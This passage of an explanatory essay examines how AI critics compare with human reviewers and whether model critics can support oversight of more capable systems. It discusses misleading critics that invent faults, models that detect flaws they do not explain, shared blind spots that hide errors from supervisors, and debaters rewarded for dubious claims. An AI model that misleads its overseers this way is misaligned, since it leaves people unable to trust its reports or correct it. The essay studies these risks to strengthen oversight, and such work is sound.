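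Finding out what people or models are capable of would require comparing the best of each. The human side might be several specialists with a week to rerun the analysis and argue with one another about the results. The model would be the newest available, with tools and as many drafts as it could use. King and Worthington come closest on the human side, and say they know of no human reviews written under better conditions. But most of their papers had only one human reviewer, and a single academic, even in good conditions, doesn't show the limit of what people can do.

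### What researchers should report about the people

The problem predates AI reviewers. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim, based on one person's answers, that a program had beaten people at classifying images. They recommend giving people and programs the same material, testing the task on a few people first, and keeping members of the research team out of the human group. They also warn that a long session can make human ability look worse than it is, because people get tired.

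McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a more detailed list. Their standard covers reports on whether AI models have dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology, but they say that many of its points apply elsewhere. The rules for human baselines draw on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of people and their qualifications
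- their scores
- the time they had and the resources they could use.

For full credit under the standard, a report should also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated the human participants, how long the participants actually took, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the model's. The standard gives an invented example of 15 experts with doctorates who earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They may use the internet but not AI assistants.

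The CriticGPT paper predates this standard but meets part of it. McAleese and colleagues report the contractors' experience, their tools and the time they typically took, and give intervals for the preference rates on natural bugs. They don't say how many contractors took part, whether there was a time limit or what the contractors earned.

The number of people matters even when there are plenty of critiques. Suppose five contractors write 20 critiques each. Four of them catch 60% of the bugs, and the fifth, who is bored, catches 10%. The bored contractor lowers the human average from 60% to 50%, which adds ten points to the model's lead. With fifty contractors, one bored person would lower the average by only one point.

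King and Worthington say more about how the service chose and motivated its reviewers, and they disclose how the human and matched AI conditions differed. Their main description gives the number of human reviews, but not how many people wrote them or how long a reviewer typically spent on one.

Cowley and colleagues also advise researchers to consider leaving out tasks so hard or frustrating that people lose interest. In the CriticGPT experiment, OpenAI's contractors used a model to screen the planted bugs for difficulty, but McAleese and colleagues describe no similar check on whether a person could reasonably be expected to find the bugs.

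McCaslin and colleagues point out that a badly supported human group gives an artificially low baseline. In their field, this could make a model look more dangerous than it is. When models and people are compared as critics, it makes the model look like a better replacement for people than it is.

### Ordinary raters or experts

The case for testing ordinary raters is practical. If OpenAI wants to know whether CriticGPT would find more bugs than its current contractors, those contractors are the right people to test. Learning that a few brilliant programmers could do better would be little help if none of them were willing to check ChatGPT's answers full-time.

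But such a result depends on whom the company hires. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would gain more from the model or from hiring contractors who know the relevant libraries. It can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. If a conference triples its committee and the average reviewer gets worse, last year's AI reviewer may become better than the average.

Experts are the better choice for claims about human ability. McCaslin and colleagues think experts are often the most informative comparison in their own field, because people commonly treat expert performance as the threshold for a highly capable model. They add that human performance is a steadier reference point than the latest model's score. But experts are expensive and scarce, so studies tend to use few of them, which makes the results noisy. Experts who all come from one laboratory may also share its blind spots.

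Cowley and colleagues suggest that some questions call for novices, some for experts and some for both. With code, researchers could give the same hundred programs to ordinary contractors, senior engineers and the maintainers of the libraries involved, and pay them all for the faults they find. If the model beat the contractors and the engineers but lost to the maintainers, a company could use the model for most code and pay maintainers to check the programs that rely heavily on their libraries.

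## What beating human critics implies for overseeing more capable systems

OpenAI wanted more from CriticGPT than a higher bug count. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will soon be "unable to reliably assess the quality or correctness" of what models write. RLHF would then reward whatever looks right to people who can't tell. Model critics are supposed to prevent this, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

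1. Models find faults that people miss.
2. Checking a fault that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it.
3. So people with model critics can supervise work they could not judge alone.

Saunders and colleagues hoped in 2022 that "an equally smart critique model can help humans to notice" flaws in a model's answers. This approach is attractive because human raters stay much the same from year to year, while a critic built from the same model that wrote the answer improves whenever that model does. The researchers suggest training further assistants to help people judge the critiques if those become hard to check.

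The argument holds fully in one of the test tasks, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The model has to set each of nine letters to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One clause required g to be false, f to be true, or a to be true. The model had set g to true and both f and a to false, and the critique named that clause. Anyone can confirm the fault by checking three values, even without knowing how to solve the puzzle, and the same check would expose a false criticism. A list of a million clauses would make the puzzle harder to solve, but checking a criticism of one clause would still require looking at only three values.

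### Work without an answer key

The first claim has the best support, but most of that support comes from cases where people could verify the errors, either because researchers had planted them or because a specialist confirmed them after a model reported them.

In these studies, a fault counts as found only if a person recognises it once they see it, which limits what a model's win over human critics can show. An expert who couldn't follow a correct criticism might well mark it as an invented problem. The studies therefore measure how well models find faults that people overlook but can understand. In more advanced work, such faults may be a smaller share of all faults.

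McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no answer key, but they needed an answer key to train it, so they used deliberately planted bugs. People can plant bugs in programs slightly beyond their understanding. For example, a contractor could delete the line that rejects negative payments from a program far too complicated for them to have written, and see that it fails. But planting produces only faults that a person could think of.

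Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. They also warn that their raters made mistakes even on short summaries and would make more on harder tasks, so the gains might not carry over to those tasks.

Some work can be checked even when nobody understands it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof that no mathematician could follow, so nobody needs a critic to know that the proof is valid. People may still need a critic to notice that the formal statement isn't quite the theorem they meant, as happened with 11 of the 50 translated theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. No such check exists for a business strategy or a plan for making AI safe.

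### When a criticism is as hard to check as the work

Suppose an AI system writes the software that handles a hospital's drug orders. A critic reports that a patient could get a double dose if a nurse edits an order while two parts of the software are exchanging data during the hour when the clocks go back. The critic may have found a subtle bug, but to confirm it, the reader has to understand both parts and how they exchange data, which is most of the work of reviewing the software.

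Other criticisms depend on knowledge that the reader lacks. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer raises complex economic questions, which may require predicting the effects of climate change. Breaking the problem into smaller pieces doesn't help if each piece is as hard as the whole.

A critic can even find every fault and leave the judge no better off. Imagine that half of a set of works are faulty. The critic names the real fault in each faulty work but also invents one for each sound work, and the judge rejects a work whenever the criticism seems right:

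| Real criticisms the judge accepts | Invented criticisms the judge accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |

The critic is the same in every row of the table. Only the judge's ability to tell its real criticisms from its invented ones changes, and in the last row the judge does no better than chance. The logic puzzle belongs at the top of the table. The programming contest problems probably belong nearer the bottom, since critiques did not significantly improve contractors' choices on them.

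Training a critic to win approval could raise the numbers in both of the first two columns, although planted bugs are a partial defence.

### Faults a model detects but does not explain

A critique doesn't help people find a flaw it leaves out, even one they could easily check. Saunders and colleagues tested for such omissions by comparing the same model's ability to generate answers, to discriminate (judge whether an answer has a flaw) and to critique (state what the flaw is).

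These abilities are hard to compare directly, so the researchers turned each into a way of choosing between two answers that the model had written to the same question:

- For generation, they took an answer at random.
- For discrimination, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed.
- For critiquing, the model criticised both answers, a person judged whether each criticism was valid and how severe it was, and the researchers took the answer that came off better.

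They then measured how often the chosen answers were right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, for example, choosing at random between two gives a right answer 60% of the time. A perfect chooser fails only when both are wrong, so it succeeds 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. If choosing by the model's ratings succeeds 76% of the time and choosing by its critiques succeeds 70%, the 6-point difference is the gap between discrimination and critiquing. This gap suggests the ratings draw on information the critiques don't convey.

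Choosing by either ratings or critiques beat choosing at random, except where the model could not do the task at all. The gap between the two depended on the task:

| Task | Which chose better answers |
|---|---|
| Summaries | The model's ratings |
| 3-SAT puzzles | The model's ratings |
| Adding six-digit numbers | The model's critiques |
| Reading-comprehension questions | The model's critiques |

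It may seem odd that critiques can ever do better, since the model has to detect a flaw before it can describe one. But the critiques get help from whoever checks them. A model can try out a criticism it has little confidence in, and the person throws it away if it is wrong. (In the last three tasks, a program with the right answers stood in for the person.)

For summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. On most other tasks it may have narrowed as models grew, but on reading comprehension it tended to widen. Saunders and colleagues concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge they did not express as critiques, and that it was unclear whether anyone could close the gap in general.

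A model that is better at judging work than at explaining its faults isn't necessarily hiding something. It might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries are often poor. That helps it judge a summary without finding a specific fault to criticise. A model that could tell a plan was dangerous but couldn't put the reasons into words would be more worrying. The researchers list this possibility as a limitation of their whole approach and say it may be a core difficulty of alignment.

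McAleese and colleagues later trained a much better critic, but they compared it with contractors and ChatGPT, not with its own ability to tell good code from bad. Their closest comparison was with tampering detectors, which had learned to look for signs of editing rather than for faults.

Information that a model has about flaws but leaves out of its critiques could still be useful as a warning. If a model rates an answer as probably flawed but none of its criticisms hold up, a company could send the answer to an expert, who would still have to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it.

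### Authors and critics with the same blind spots

Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. They wanted the model to recognise as a critic any mistake it could recognise as a writer. The drawback is that if a mistake comes from something the model has learned wrongly, it will not recognise the mistake in either role.

This matters more with each round of corrections. Say that a model's work contains 100 faults. Sixty are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and 40 come from false beliefs about the subject. A critic built from the same model catches 80% of the slips but only 5% of the faults that come from false beliefs:

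| | Slips | Faults from false beliefs | Share the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| After correction, before a second review | 12 | 38 | 23% |

The critic hasn't changed, but its recall has fallen by more than half because it can't detect most of the remaining faults. The work still has 38 or 39 faults, but a supervisor who saw reported faults drop from 50 to about 12 might conclude that it was nearly clean. Training the author against the critic would have a similar effect, since it would remove the faults the critic can find and leave the rest.

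The 2026 comparisons of reviews suggest that models share some blind spots. The three models in the Carnegie Mellon study often raised the same problems, though this was partly because some problems are easier to find. Several leading models missed the error in the AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), models also preferred their own output to better human work.

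A critic can evidently still find many of an author's mistakes when the two share an origin. CriticGPT started from the same pre-trained model as ChatGPT, yet its critiques of ChatGPT's natural bugs beat the contractors'. But contractors had already caught every one of those bugs, so the test left out any mistake that ChatGPT, CriticGPT and the contractors would all have missed. The system that finally found the error in the Manin proof was also an AI system, which suggests that a differently built critic can find some errors that related systems miss.

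None of these results isolates the effect of using the same model to write and critique the work. Researchers could measure that effect by collecting work from several models, having experts list the faults, and comparing how often each critic catches faults in work by its own model and by the other models.

### Judging research proposals

Planning AI safety research is a good example of work without an answer key, and AI companies would like to automate it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals from bad ones.

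Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers outside their discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher reported holding with strong confidence.

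For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, also scored them, and their scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the first researcher's choice on 60% of the pairs.

Even 60% may overstate the models' skill. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%. If 19 people flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average and the unluckiest about 40%. Fable 5 probably has some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. The other 18 models show little sign of skill.

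Two of those 18, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their general ability did not obviously help here.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake. The models were instructed not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered its question, but they did so anyway. This was a poor way to tell the proposals apart, because Opus 4.6 had written every one to answer its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs.

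However, the experts' choices may not identify the better project. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which did better, and all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share tastes that a good judge would reject. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong also objects that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search.

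TASTE also tests judging rather than critique writing. A model might list a proposal's faults accurately but weigh them wrongly, and a researcher who read the list could do the weighing instead. The result is therefore weak evidence against using AI critics to assist people, but stronger evidence against replacing people with AI judges, at least on questions where nobody can check the judges' verdicts.

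Models seem to perform very differently on research that produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

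The two tests differ in more than whether there is a score, so they don't establish that models have overtaken experts wherever there is a score and nowhere else. Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, and a model that runs experiments gets feedback it can use to correct a bad first guess, which a model judging a proposal does not. A cleaner comparison would be to carry out some of the proposals from TASTE and check whether the researchers or the models had picked the more fruitful ones.

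### Tests with people who know less than the critic

Nobody can yet measure how well people supervise work that is beyond all human experts. But researchers can test a similar situation on a smaller scale by having people judge work beyond their own knowledge with a model's help, then comparing their judgments with those of experts. This design is often called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts.

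Anthropic's 2022 study used a simple setup in which people chatted with a model about exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts, and the researchers counted how many final answers were right. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that counting right answers isn't enough. If a judge rejects a flawed solution for a bad reason, the verdict is correct but there is no reason to expect the next one to be. To test whether judges find the actual fault, researchers need long solutions in which experts have already marked the errors. Recchia and colleagues built five such collections:

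| Collection | What it contains | Usable items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written solutions to medical questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science questions, with flawed solutions written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed solutions in mathematics | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against programs | 1,266 |
| CELS | Answers about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 |

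Each model in their tests had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, explain the flaw. A second model compared its explanation with the expert's. The tests resemble Saunders and colleagues' comparison of discriminating and critiquing, but use experts' answers as the standard.

One part of Python650 consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify the error. For example, an argument might be that a program fails because it is too slow, when it actually fails because it crashes on an empty list. A study that counted only verdicts would score a judge who accepted this argument as correct.

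The eight models that Recchia and colleagues tested, all from 2024 and 2025, varied enough in ability that weaker ones could stand in for the human judge in cheap trial runs. The more important experiment would need people without medical training to judge the answers about surgery. One group would have no help, one would have an honest critic, and one would have a critic instructed to mislead them. The volunteers would have to name the fault, and researchers would use surgeons' notes to check whether they were right. Researchers could then repeat the test with increasingly strong critics while keeping the volunteers' level of expertise the same.

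The case for using model critics to oversee more capable systems would be much stronger if honest critics helped more as they improved and misleading critics gained little. If misleading critics gained just as much, a more capable critic would be more dangerous and not more useful. Recchia and colleagues draw a similar distinction for debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Debate might work less well on hard questions because judges find them confusing, which gives models no reason to be dishonest. Alternatively, debaters on both sides might learn that dubious claims win, which would give them a reason to make such claims.

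*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also calls on researchers to develop tests of oversight for tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate. These tests can greatly widen the gap between judge and author, but they are limited to questions that some expert can answer, because otherwise there would be nothing to score the judges against.

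### How far the wins carry

On an optimistic view, model critics at first only have to help people supervise a model slightly more capable than the last one, which can then serve as a better critic for its successor. The realistic alternative is also contractors who work alone and miss most of what CriticGPT catches, so even a critic with blind spots is better than none, provided that people don't become less careful because they have one.

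A sceptic would reply that small risks add up. If each step has a 5% chance of letting a serious flaw into the next model unnoticed, the chance of getting through ten steps without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, which they are not, since a flawed model would help check its own successor. The flaws that survive would tend to be those neither people nor critics can see, so the reports would look better and better.

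The optimists' case is well supported for work that an expert could check with enough time, which covers most of what companies use critics for today. Beyond that, their case depends on the claim that checking is easier than finding. A model's win over human critics barely tests this claim, because a higher bug count shows that the model is good at finding errors but doesn't show whether people can tell its real discoveries from its mistakes. The evidence on whether they can, from team experiments and contest problems, is mixed.

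In their work on automated safety research, Anthropic's researchers had AI agents study failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks already exist, partly because this is comparatively safe. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets its errors pass. They class scalable oversight as one such task.
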